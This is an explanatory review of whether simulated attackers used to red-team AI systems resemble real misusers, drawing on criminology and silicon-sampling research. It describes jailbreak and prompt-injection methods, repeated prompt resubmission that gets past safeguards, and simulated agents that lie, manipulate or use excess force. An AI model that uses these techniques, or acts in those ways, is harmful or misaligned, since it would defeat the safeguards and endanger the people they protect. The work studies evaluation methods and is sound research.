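# Do simulated attackers resemble how real people misuse AI systems?

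## Simulated attackers and what it means for them to resemble real ones

A simulated attacker is a language model, or a fixed set of prompts, used to imitate someone trying to misuse an AI system. AI developers and academic researchers run simulated attackers against chatbots and other AI products, count how often the attacks succeed, and draw conclusions about risk from the count. How well those conclusions apply to real misuse depends on how closely the simulated attackers resemble real ones.

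*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how AI agents assist with illicit tasks, describes one such attacker. A language model plays an offender and works through the phases of a task in conversation with the system under test, using feedback from two evaluators to choose its next message. The researchers limit the number of strategies it can try and the number of turns for each, then measure the probability that it succeeds within those limits. The simulated attacker has no option to give up early, whereas a real person might ask a chatbot for a phishing email, get one refusal and close the window.

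*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the median player on Crucible, a platform of AI security challenges, made 18 attempts, while the most persistent made 37,698. These players were trying to win a game, so the figures don't show how long a real offender would keep trying. For a simulated attacker, the experimenter chooses the number of attempts, and that choice affects the result. The automated attacker in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reached half of its objectives with 30 queries per objective and 84% with 256.

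### The vocabulary

Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm or commit an offence. It excludes accidents and cases where a system goes wrong without anyone deliberately causing it. A safeguard is anything a developer does to stop or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse, running classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), or banning accounts. Developers increasingly combine several safeguards so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system, a strategy the International AI Safety Report (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

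Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker. In automated red-teaming, a model plays that role. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) attribute the interest in automation to two problems with human red-teaming: it is hard to scale, and it exposes the testers to a great deal of harmful material. Many automated attackers use a persona, a written description of a person that a language model is told to act as. Deng and colleagues wrote four by hand: a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. Researchers usually measure the outcome by the attack success rate, the share of simulated attempts that produce the harmful output sought.

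Two more terms help relate these tests to real-world harm. A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and what could stop them. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than without it. A model that readily answers a question gives little uplift if a library book answers it just as well.

### Finding flaws and forecasting people

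Simulated attackers serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to find flaws. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe much red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof" that produces examples of bad behaviour, some of which nobody had thought to look for. One working jailbreak proves that a flaw exists, and the developer can start to fix it whether or not a person would ever have typed that prompt. An unrealistic attacker may even be better at finding flaws, because it doesn't tire and will try odd things.

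Deng and colleagues' method is designed to find prompts that work. When their program generates a new persona, a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how well the persona suits the harmful prompt at hand, and the program keeps whichever of the old and new personas scores higher. This is a sensible way to search, but it doesn't show how many people who fit a persona attack chatbots, or how they would do it. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, states explicitly that the method does not aim to reproduce the strategies that human red-teamers with those identities would use.

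The other purpose is to forecast what people will do, which depends on the simulated attackers resembling real ones. Asadi, Appiah and colleagues, in *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, propose 128 personas, including threat actors, as "crash dummies" for security testing. That comparison sets a high standard, because a crash dummy is useful only if its weight and joints match those of a human body. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built a benchmark to check whether language models meet anything like that standard.

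Chouldechova and colleagues explain that what an attack success rate estimates depends on a threat model. The threat model has three parts: a criterion of success, a distribution of goals (what attackers ask for, and how often), and the conditions under which attackers work, such as their resources and information. Changing any part changes what the rate estimates, so an 80% success rate in a flaw-finding test is not a forecast that the system will be 80% unsafe.

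Resubmitting the same harmful prompt can be enough to get past an AI system's safeguards. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each independent try. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that someone who tries 392 times has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%, of at least one success. (The figure of 392 comes from a published study that sampled that many responses per prompt and compared its success rate with that of a rival method judged on a single response.) By the same formula, someone who stops after 18 tries on the same system has about a 17% chance, and someone who stops after one has a 1% chance. In an experiment with an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues resubmitted 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The study that supplied the prompts had reported 31% for single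 tries, but the two studies used different judges, so the gap is only approximate.

A simulated attacker can also have the wrong goals. Those 160 prompts were supposed to be harmful, yet they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate the relevant OpenAI policy. Even if the attacker pursued such goals exactly as a person would, its success rate would not show what real misusers obtain.

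What a forecast needs instead can be seen in Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and theirs concerns a hypothetical developer worried about novices attempting large-scale harm. They express the yearly risk as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

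where $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ the chance of success for someone who invests time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time that people are willing to invest. The uplift is $R$ with the safeguarded assistant available minus $R$ with no assistant at all. Red-teaming enters through $p(t)$, because it shows how much time an attacker loses in getting round the safeguards.

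Suppose a novice can make ten useful requests a day to an unprotected assistant and needs 200 answers, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards for all 200 adds another 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 that they would otherwise have had on day 20. This delay removes nearly all of the risk if almost all attackers give up within a month, but rather little if most are willing to spend a year. The red team can't show how long real attackers would persist, because its members are paid to continue. Clymer and colleagues take $f_T$ from the judgement of threat-model experts.

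There is still a respectable argument for using unrealistic attackers in forecasts. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more competent on average than real novices, with at least equal resources, so that any error overstates the risk. If these red-teamers cannot get through, novices probably cannot either. But if they do get through, that does not show whether weaker, lazier or less well-paid attackers would have. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that too many cautious assumptions can leave evaluations "crying wolf". The result is also an upper bound on risk only if the red-teamers are at least as capable as real attackers in every way that matters. That includes ways that have little to do with writing prompts, such as buying a ready-made jailbreak on the dark web, which Clymer and colleagues would allow their red team to do.

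### What criminology brings

The most useful criminological work on how offenders make decisions is the rational choice perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke set out in a 1985 paper. In *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986, reissued 2017), they start from the premise that "offenders seek to benefit themselves by their criminal behavior", and that doing so involves choices, however rudimentary. They argue that analysts should study specific crimes, since even "residential burglary" covers different people using different methods in suburbs, public housing and wealthy enclaves. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) makes the same point about car theft, where a joyrider wants acceleration, a thief who sells parts may want an older car, and someone who just needs to get home takes whatever is easiest. A crime script, which describes an offence step by step, applies the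 same rule in finer detail. Cornish and Clarke also separate involvement, the slow process by which a person takes up, continues or abandons a kind of crime, from the event, the quick decisions within a single offence. An automated attacker that is given a harmful objective at the start simulates only part of the event, and leaves out involvement entirely.

The rationality in question is bounded, meaning that people choose with limited time, knowledge and attention, usually by rules of thumb. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the term, contrasted it with the "economic man" of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes economic man as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to work out the best one. Felson and Clarke's offender weighs a few benefits and risks at a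 time, mostly the immediate ones, and thinks less about eventual punishment than about the chance that someone will step in on the spot. Several studies in Cornish and Clarke's volume found that many robberies were impulsive and unplanned.

Small obstacles can therefore have large effects. *Opportunity makes the thief*, Clarke's 2012 retrospective, describes motorcycle theft in West Germany. Laws requiring riders to wear helmets took effect there in 1980, and enforcement tightened over the following years. Recorded thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. A thief could have brought a helmet, but Clarke's explanation is that many thefts were unplanned, and an opportunist riding without one would stand out at once. An automated attacker that can make hundreds of queries is a poor model of that thief. It is also limited, but by what it knows and how inventive it is.

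Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, focuses on circumstances more than decisions. It holds that a predatory crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet at the same time and place, with no capable guardian present. A neighbour or doorman can act as a guardian simply by being there, and the guardian is seldom a police officer. Felson and Clarke use the theory to explain why burglary rose in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, without assuming that more people became criminally inclined: more homes stood empty in the daytime as more women took full-time paid work, and household goods became lighter and easier to carry off. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale.

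Applied to AI misuse, the theory shows that the attack success rate measures only part of what a crime requires. Red-teaming treats the model as the target, but a fraudster uses the model as a tool, and the target is the person whose money they want to steal. After the model writes a phishing email, the fraud still depends on the recipient believing it and the bank letting the payment through.

Criminologists also faced an early version of the simulation problem. They could hardly accompany burglars on real burglaries, so some studied how burglars choose houses by showing them videos or photographs. Cornish and Clarke warned that such exercises might miss essential parts of the real decision and, at worst, lay "a largely fictional gloss of rationality" over what offenders had done. A language model asked to act as a criminal and explain its next move seems at least as likely to make criminal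 decisions look more rational than they are.

### Five respects of resemblance

A simulated attacker can resemble real attackers closely in one way and poorly in another, so calling it "realistic" overall is not very useful. Five kinds of resemblance matter for a forecast.

**Who attacks, and why.** Clymer and colleagues consider a lone attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A fraud gang or a bored teenager would be a different kind of attacker. A forecast of misuse needs to include the right kinds of people, in the right proportions, with the goals they actually have. Survey researchers who use language models in place of respondents face a similar task, and they call the degree of match algorithmic fidelity.

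**How attackers search.** Search here means how an offender finds and chooses targets, tools and methods. Experimenters usually give a simulated attacker its objective and the system to attack, whereas a real person has to think of the scheme and then decide whether to use this AI system, another one or none.

**How much effort they make.** Effort is the time, money and skill an offender is willing to put in before giving up. The risk formula uses time, $f_T$, as a proxy for effort. In most simulations, the experimenter sets effort as a budget.

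**What they do when blocked.** A person whose request is refused may rephrase it, switch to another model, turn to a different offence or drop the idea. Criminologists call it displacement when offending moves to another place, time, target, method, tool or offence. Clymer and colleagues start from the much simpler assumption that novices will make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that all of them can be made to err on the side of caution.

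**Who they work with.** The same risk model treats each attempt as independent of the others. Yet Clymer and colleagues also expect people with no harmful intent to discover jailbreaks and share them, which lets novices use jailbreaks they lack the skill to find. A simulation with one attacker and one model leaves out this sharing.

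## How simulated attackers are built

Researchers build simulated attackers in four main ways. They write a fixed set of prompts, instruct a language model to act as a persona, train a model by rewarding it when an attack works, or place a model in a simulated world with a crime to commit. With each method, they make in advance some of the decisions a real offender would have to make. Hardly any researchers score a simulated attacker on how closely it resembles a person.

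### Fixed prompts

The simplest simulated attacker is a program that uses no model and sends the system under test messages that experts wrote in advance. These can be a list of harmful requests, or a sequence of messages that leads up to one, as in the UK AI Security Institute's fraud evaluation. A judge (a person or another model) labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the result is the share of harmful answers. The program doesn't try to improve the messages as it runs, so the attack depends entirely on which harms the experts chose and how they worded the requests. Because every system receives the same text, this design works well for comparing two models, or one model before and after a change.

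A fixed list of prompts is a poor model of a persistent person because it can't rephrase a request after a refusal. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, sent four sets of prompts that they class as human red-teaming to eight large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No set drew harmful answers from any model on more than 8% of its prompts. Published sets also become less useful over time, because their prompts may end up in new models' training data. An attack success rate of 1% or 2% therefore shows that a model handles familiar, blunt requests well, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a person who kept rewording a request.

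### Models acting as personas

In the second design, researchers give a model a persona and either a situation or a harmful request, and the model responds with an action or a new prompt. Some projects only record what each persona does, while others search for the personas that do the most damage.

The security testbed that Asadi and colleagues proposed belongs to the first group. They took its 128 personas from 35 articles on security and privacy, sorted them into regular users, attackers and security practitioners, and added numerical traits, such as a tolerance for risk from 1 to 5. In one scenario an email arrives, and the persona may delete it, mark it as spam, click a link or download an attachment. A language model then reads what the persona did and grades the same traits from 1 to 5. The Persona Fidelity Index is the cosine similarity between the assigned traits $C$ and the observed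 traits $S$:

$$\mathrm{PFI} = \frac{C\cdot S}{|C|\,|S|}$$

Cosine similarity compares the proportions between traits and ignores their overall level. Asadi and colleagues read 1 as a perfect match and 0 as complete disparity, but a persona with a 1 on every trait that behaves like a 5 on every trait would also score 1.

The index compares a persona only with its own description, so even a better formula would not make it a test of realism. If the article behind an attacker persona got real attackers wrong, a faithful performance would repeat the mistake. The early results cover three personas, all played by the model Grok 3. Asadi and colleagues also plan to compare the personas with three expert security analysts by how many vulnerabilities each group finds.

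### PersonaTeaming

PersonaTeaming searches for personas that produce successful attacks. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, built it on RainbowPlus, an automated red-teaming program that starts with a pool of harmful prompts and has a language model rewrite them repeatedly. Each rewrite follows a given risk category and attack style, and PersonaTeaming adds a persona to those instructions. Expert personas have a professional background and skills suited to manipulation. Ordinary-user personas focus more on demographic details such as age, ethnicity, religion, politics and wealth.

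The program can use one persona throughout or generate new ones to suit each prompt. The instructions for generating experts already favor success, since they call for a persona "particularly effective at generating harmful variations" of the prompt. The instructions for ordinary users emphasize at length that the personas should be everyday people. Deng and colleagues (2026) say this is necessary because language models tend to write personas of red-teamers even when asked for something else.

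In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers. Each of the nine conditions had 2,000 rewritten prompts. The 2026 paper extended the test to six target models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, but GPT-4o still wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

Both papers report the attack success rate, along with the share of iterations that produced at least one success. They measure diversity as one minus Self-BLEU, a score for how many words the prompts have in common, so a higher figure means less repetition. Two further measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each successful prompt, the researchers subtract the embedding of the most similar failed prompt, or of the original prompt from which it descends. This gives a vector $v_i$ that represents the change. They then average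 the distance between all pairs of these vectors:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert$$

A high value means that the successful prompts departed from the failed or original ones in many different directions.

| Condition | Success on GPT-4o | Mean success, six models | Mean diversity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With political strategist | 18% | 21.0% | 0.553 |
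| With historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |
| Generated experts, no RainbowPlus | 16% | 19.0% | 0.510 |
| Generated ordinary users, no RainbowPlus | 8% | 14.2% | 0.535 |

Expert personas raised the success rate in both papers. The 2025 paper reported that every persona added to RainbowPlus raised it, but across six models the mother and yoga instructor personas scored slightly below the baseline. The later paper has the same GPT-4o figures as the earlier one, so it extends the first experiment but does not independently replicate it.

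The comparison of fixed experts with fixed ordinary users also uses only two personas of each kind. The historical revisionist's lead may have little to do with his identity. Deng and colleagues noted in 2025 that his prompts resembled an attack style already on RainbowPlus's list. Their later explanation is that stated motives and goals raise the success rate, while demographic details mostly add variety.

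None of these measures compares the prompts with those of real attackers. The success rate depends on how a judge rates the answers, diversity measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and the distances measure how far they are from failed or original prompts. A program could do well on all of them with prompts that no real attacker would write. Deng and colleagues suggest that the successful prompts from generated ordinary users may reflect how everyday people phrase things, but they did not check this against real requests.

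The 2026 paper's study of 11 practitioners, whose work includes red-teaming generative AI, is the closest thing to a check on realism. One practitioner said most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Ten of the 11 wrote a persona based on themselves, and people writing in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than those who had invented a character. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. Such hesitation may well affect what real people ask for, but neither paper includes a measure that would show whether a simulated attacker lacks it.

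### Keeping only what works

Many automated attackers discard failures and build on successes. This saves effort in a search for flaws, but it also changes the mix of simulated users that remains. Suppose a pool of 1,000 personas contains 900 novices, who succeed 2% of the time, and 100 experts, who succeed 20% of the time. If each persona makes one attempt, we would expect 18 novices and 20 experts to succeed, so experts would make up 53% of the successes despite being 10% of the pool.

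If the researchers then keep only the 38 successful personas and run them again at the same rates, they can expect about 0.4 successes from novices and 4 from experts. Experts would make up 92% of the successes. The overall success rate would rise from 3.8% in the original pool to 11.5%, even though the system under test is no weaker. Each round multiplies the ratio of experts to novices by ten, because experts are ten times as likely to succeed.

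If the original mix and the two success rates were accurate, the 53% figure would correctly describe who obtains harmful output, but not who tries to. The figure also depends heavily on the original mix. A program that generated 500 novices and 500 experts would produce, on average, 10 novice successes and 100 expert successes, so experts would make up 91% of the successes.

In AutoRed, Diao and colleagues found that about half of the 820 prompts that passed the strictest filter came from personas with advanced skills, and only 57 came from beginners. Without knowing the mix of skills in the starting pool, we can't tell how much of that gap the filter produced. Keeping the failures makes this distortion easy to undo. For example, if 18 novices succeeded and the success rate for novices was 2%, the pool started with 900 novices. Deng and colleagues also recommend reporting the personas that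 failed, but their reason is to stop readers from treating the results as a ranking of which identities make the best attackers.

### Attackers trained by reward

A third kind of simulated attacker learns from its results. Researchers supply a model to train, a target and a way to judge success. The attacker writes an attack, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write similar attacks if the score was high. This procedure is called reinforcement learning. In one scheme from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a successful attack scores 0.2, a failed one scores 0, and a response without a properly formatted attack scores -0.2. Once trained, the attacker can generate new attacks on demand.

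Such an attacker maximises its expected reward, so what it learns depends on what the reward leaves out. The scheme above penalises bad formatting but not the time or money spent or the risk of getting caught. Cornish and Clarke's offenders weigh these against the benefits, however roughly. Nothing in this attacker's reward leads it to abandon a difficult target for an easier one.

OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its own systems, and keeps it separate from the models it releases. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, where an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The agent's user is usually the victim of these attacks, whereas in most of the misuse discussed here the user is the offender. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful exploits and rewarded the defending models for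 resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. How well this training protects against human attackers depends on how similar their attacks are to GPT-Red's.

OpenAI also trained an attacker to target its browser agent. This attacker could try out a candidate in a simulator while it was still reasoning, before committing to the attack. A person can also test attacks beforehand, but this takes time and may lose them an account.

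Training an attacker with rewards tends to narrow the range of its attacks. Once a few approaches earn rewards, the attacker uses them more often and has fewer chances to discover others. OpenAI described this problem in earlier work, where automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), training the defender at the same time delayed the narrowing, but the experimental groups had converged by iteration 24. A companion paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

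Researchers can also reward variety directly. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In one comparison, this slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some other settings, including those that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed. Even when the method works, it doesn't account for how common each kind of attack is among real offenders. If most real attempts are crude and repetitive, a simulated attacker that varies its attacks may resemble real offenders less than one that repeats itself.

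### Agents in a simulated world

The fourth design places the attacker in a simulated world. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 11 text-based maps, including a prison, a hospital and a shopping mall, each with about 16 locations and seven characters. Its 40 tasks combine these maps with objectives such as theft, kidnapping and smuggling. On each turn, the attacking model receives only what its team of up to four members could observe, then updates its plan and chooses an action. A judge model assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and the program uses them to draw one at random. A third model then updates the world, where guards may investigate, raise an alarm or arrest the team. The output is a record of the whole attempt, from the first plan to success or capture.

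This covers much more of a crime than a single prompt does, because the attacker has to find its way around, coordinate people and cope with interference. However, the researchers still choose the crime, the place and when to stop. A run ends after 60 turns, or after 30 turns without progress, a limit that Tang and colleagues set to save computing costs. This rule doesn't model a person's decision to give up, such as when a burglar leaves because a neighbour has looked out of the window.

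Tang and colleagues ran eight models through every task three times. By the median judge's figures, the average move had a 73% to 88% chance of at least partial success, depending on the model. The share of runs that ended in a completed crime varied far more, from 14% to 71%. The most sophisticated behaviour involved deceiving people and coordinating the team, with relatively little technical skill. In 133 of 960 runs, the attacker used more force or destruction than its task required. That rate ranged from 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23% for DeepSeek-R1 on the same tasks. At most a few of the eight models could therefore be close to the human rate, and the experiment doesn't show which.

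Tang and colleagues also recruited five people to play the game, to show that the tasks were achievable. The five were AI researchers, graduate students and engineers, and between them they solved 19 of the 40 tasks. Their results can't serve as a baseline for how offenders behave.

### Criminal models and simulated criminals

*VirtualCrime* examines what a language model will do in a criminal role, which matters if people are going to hand such tasks to AI agents. In *PRISON*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025) examine what models say in such a role. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the plots of ten crime films into 60 scenarios and had eight models play the suspects for five turns each. GPT-4o then checked every sentence for five "criminal traits", including false statements, psychological manipulation and shifting blame onto innocent people. More than half of each model's sentences showed at least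 one trait. An explicit instruction to commit a further crime raised the rate by only about five percentage points in most models.

These results show how readily the models lie and manipulate when a story calls for it. They can't show that the models lie as real suspects do, because the study has no human suspects and its plots come from screenwriters. The models also didn't stay in character consistently. Under explicit instructions, GPT-4o's rate fell from 60% of sentences to 36% over the five turns, which is one sign that models have trouble playing villains. Wu and colleagues propose basing future scenarios on court transcripts and interviews by criminologists, which would bring the material closer to real offending.

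Tang and colleagues distinguish their question from the one addressed by projects such as CrimeMind and *Law in Silico*, which use model-driven agents to reproduce a population's crime statistics. For *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 10,000 agents with characteristics drawn from official data on four countries. They put each agent in a tempting situation, such as a chance to shoplift from a luxury store, with two legal options and one illegal one. They compared the share of agents that chose the illegal option with the country's recorded crime rate.

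For assault in one developed country, the model Qwen2.5-72B gave a rate of 0.25%, against an official 0.26%. Llama 3.3 70B, with the same method, gave 12%. Both models' largest overestimates were for assault in a developing country with an official rate of 0.03%, where Qwen gave 2.2% and Llama gave 41%. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess in developing countries to crimes that go unrecorded there. Under-recording is a real problem, but it can't explain why the two models' rates for the same developed country differ almost fiftyfold.

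Even the close match is hard to interpret. The official figure counts recorded offences per head of population across all situations, while the simulated figure is the share of agents who would hit someone with a bottle in one particular bar. A perfect simulation of human behaviour would not necessarily make these figures equal, since most people seldom face that situation and some offenders commit many assaults.

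## How well language models imitate survey respondents

Survey researchers can compare people with models more directly than criminologists can, because they can ask both the same question with the same answer options. In silicon sampling, a language model answers a survey many times, each time as a different persona, and researchers use its answers in place of human ones. Tests of this method are probably the best-developed evidence on whether a model given a persona resembles the people it plays.

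### Building a silicon sample

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They took people who had already answered large American surveys and turned each person's age, sex, race, politics and other details into a short first-person backstory, such as "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." After the backstory came an unfinished sentence, which GPT-3 completed with an answer. When the sentence called for four words describing Democrats, GPT-3 gave "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist" for one conservative persona. The researchers did this for every respondent and compared the simulated answers with the real ones.

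Real backstories keep the simulated population in proportion. Some groups write much more of the internet than others, so a model that invented its own respondents would invent the wrong mix. If $V$ is an answer and $B$ a backstory, then

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

The model supplies only $P(V\mid B)$, the chance that someone with a given background gives a given answer. The survey supplies $P(B)$, how common each background is. There is no representative survey of people who misuse AI, so researchers who simulate attackers have to guess $P(B)$. If they guess badly, the overall result will be wrong even if the model imitates every kind of attacker perfectly.

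### Four criteria, restated for attackers

Argyle and colleagues define algorithmic fidelity as how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that if fidelity is low, conclusions about people drawn from the model are invalid. Argyle and colleagues propose four criteria for fidelity. They set no thresholds for meeting them, but ask for repeated support across different data, measures and groups.

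A model passes the **social science Turing test** if readers can't tell its responses from human ones. Argyle and colleagues hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Researchers could test a simulated attacker this way by mixing its conversations with real misuse and asking experienced investigators to tell them apart. AI developers could do this now with conversations from accounts they have banned, and outsiders could try a rougher version with public chat logs. A pass would be fairly weak evidence that the simulated attacker resembles real ones, since every message can look real even if some kinds of message appear too often and others too rarely.

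**Backward continuity** requires that readers can infer key parts of the backstory from the response. The judges correctly guessed the writer's political leaning for 60.1% of human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, when chance would give 33%. To apply this test to attackers, judges could read a conversation and guess whether the attacker was a novice or an expert, or wanted money or revenge. Researchers can already do this with simulated attackers, because they know which persona they assigned. To do it with real attackers, they need conversations by people whose skills and motives are known, and these are scarce. The comparison matters because if judges can identify a simulated novice much more easily than a real one, the simulation is probably a caricature.

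**Forward continuity** requires a response to follow naturally from the context in form, tone and content. For instance, GPT-3 had to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with a candidate's name. Existing chat logs are best suited to testing this criterion. Researchers could cut off a real conversation just after a refusal, have the simulated attacker write the next message, and compare it with what the person did. A good simulation would keep the person's spelling, tone and level of knowledge, and would sometimes write nothing. Researchers couldn't tell from the log whether someone who left gave up or went to another chatbot.

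**Pattern correspondence** requires the links between people's ideas, backgrounds and behaviour to match those in comparable human data. GPT-3's overall vote shares were close to those of the survey's respondents. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% in the survey, and Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, against 47.7%. Its choice matched the individual respondent's in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the election. It did best when the backstory strongly indicated the vote, matching 97% of strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of independents.

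The equivalent questions about attackers include whether unskilled people give up sooner and whether people seeking money change tools more readily than people with a grudge. To answer them, researchers would need to link each person's skill and motive to everything they tried, including failed attempts. Existing data allow only partial comparisons, such as whether accounts asking for malware persist longer than accounts asking for phishing emails. The missing data matter because a forecast of misuse depends on this criterion more than on the other three.

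### How researchers' choices change the result

Researchers who use a language model to imitate survey respondents choose the model, write the prompt, decide how much to include in each persona, and set how random the answers will be. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to make these choices in several defensible ways. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much they matter.

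The first of Cummins's two studies used data from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and the other on gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways. The correlation between the two scores was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from -0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. One setup with GPT-3.5 came very close, at 0.24, when its temperature (the setting for randomness) was 1. The same setup gave -0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

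Some of this error is about as large as the error from a small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations typically missed the human correlation by 0.26. But the seven setups that did best in this comparison gave the model little or no demographic information, so they are very unlikely to have succeeded by imitating particular kinds of people.

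In the second study, Cummins revisited an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted one survey answer from a person's other answers. Argyle and colleagues had measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated among people and in the simulation, and the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 setups on 500 of the same survey's respondents. Across the 53 setups that produced enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried only one setup could have concluded that silicon sampling works well or badly, depending on the setup.

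Building a simulated attacker involves all these choices, plus choosing a judge and a limit on attempts. An attack success rate from one setup is therefore a poor basis for a forecast unless we know how much it changes under other reasonable setups. Cummins recommends choosing the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance, then reporting results across many setups. Researchers can also choose the best setup on half of the human data and test it on the other half. This worked tolerably with 500 people, where the best setup's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed with 85 people, where the chosen setup's estimate of the human correlation was off by 0.003 in the first half and 0.38 in the second. Researchers with only a few dozen real misuse cases should expect a result closer to the one with 85 people.

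### Correct averages with too little variation

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had a newer model, GPT-5.4, imitate 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey. They gave the model 14 facts about each person and simulated each person 30 times with each of two methods. Slow sampling asks the model one question or a small block of questions at a time and resets it in between, while fast sampling puts the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. Fast sampling took 3 seconds per simulated respondent, compared with 20 for slow sampling. It also cost half as much and was about as accurate or slightly more accurate on most measures.

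Fast and slow sampling both got the averages roughly right. Over 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the simulated average missed the human one by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). But the simulated answers varied far less than people's answers did. Their standard deviation was only 23% of the human one with fast sampling and 24% with slow sampling.

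The loss of variation was worst on the questions closest to crime. Respondents rated whether various acts could be justified, from 1 for never to 10 for always. Every simulated respondent chose 1 for benefit fraud, theft, bribery, wife-beating, violence against other people, political violence and terrorism. Real Singaporeans gave benefit fraud an average of 2.51, with a standard deviation of 2.20. A model that simulates the public this way will produce few offenders unless researchers write criminal intent into some of the personas, in which case the researchers determine how many offenders there are. Other setups overstate crime. In *Law in Silico*, for example, the Llama agents chose assault far too often.

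Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, suggest why variation disappears. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 facts about each person, including 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 questions about attitudes. The 31 facts predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the facts determine the models' answers much more than they determine people's.

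People with the same profile still give different answers because of their histories, moods and other things the profile doesn't record. The models mostly leave out this variation and give an answer typical of the profile. They also rely heavily on facts that sound close to the question. When GPT-5-mini answered as people with given profiles and rated their personal responsibility for reducing climate change, how much they valued caring for nature accounted for 62% of the variation that the profile could predict. Among real people it accounted for 25%, and their country mattered more.

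This makes the models poor at predicting how a particular person will answer. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.28 with those of the matched person, and GPT-5-mini's had 0.26. A simple statistical model, trained on human answers and given the same 31 facts, reached 0.44. Suchecki and Florès also put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times, but the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the persona didn't explain.

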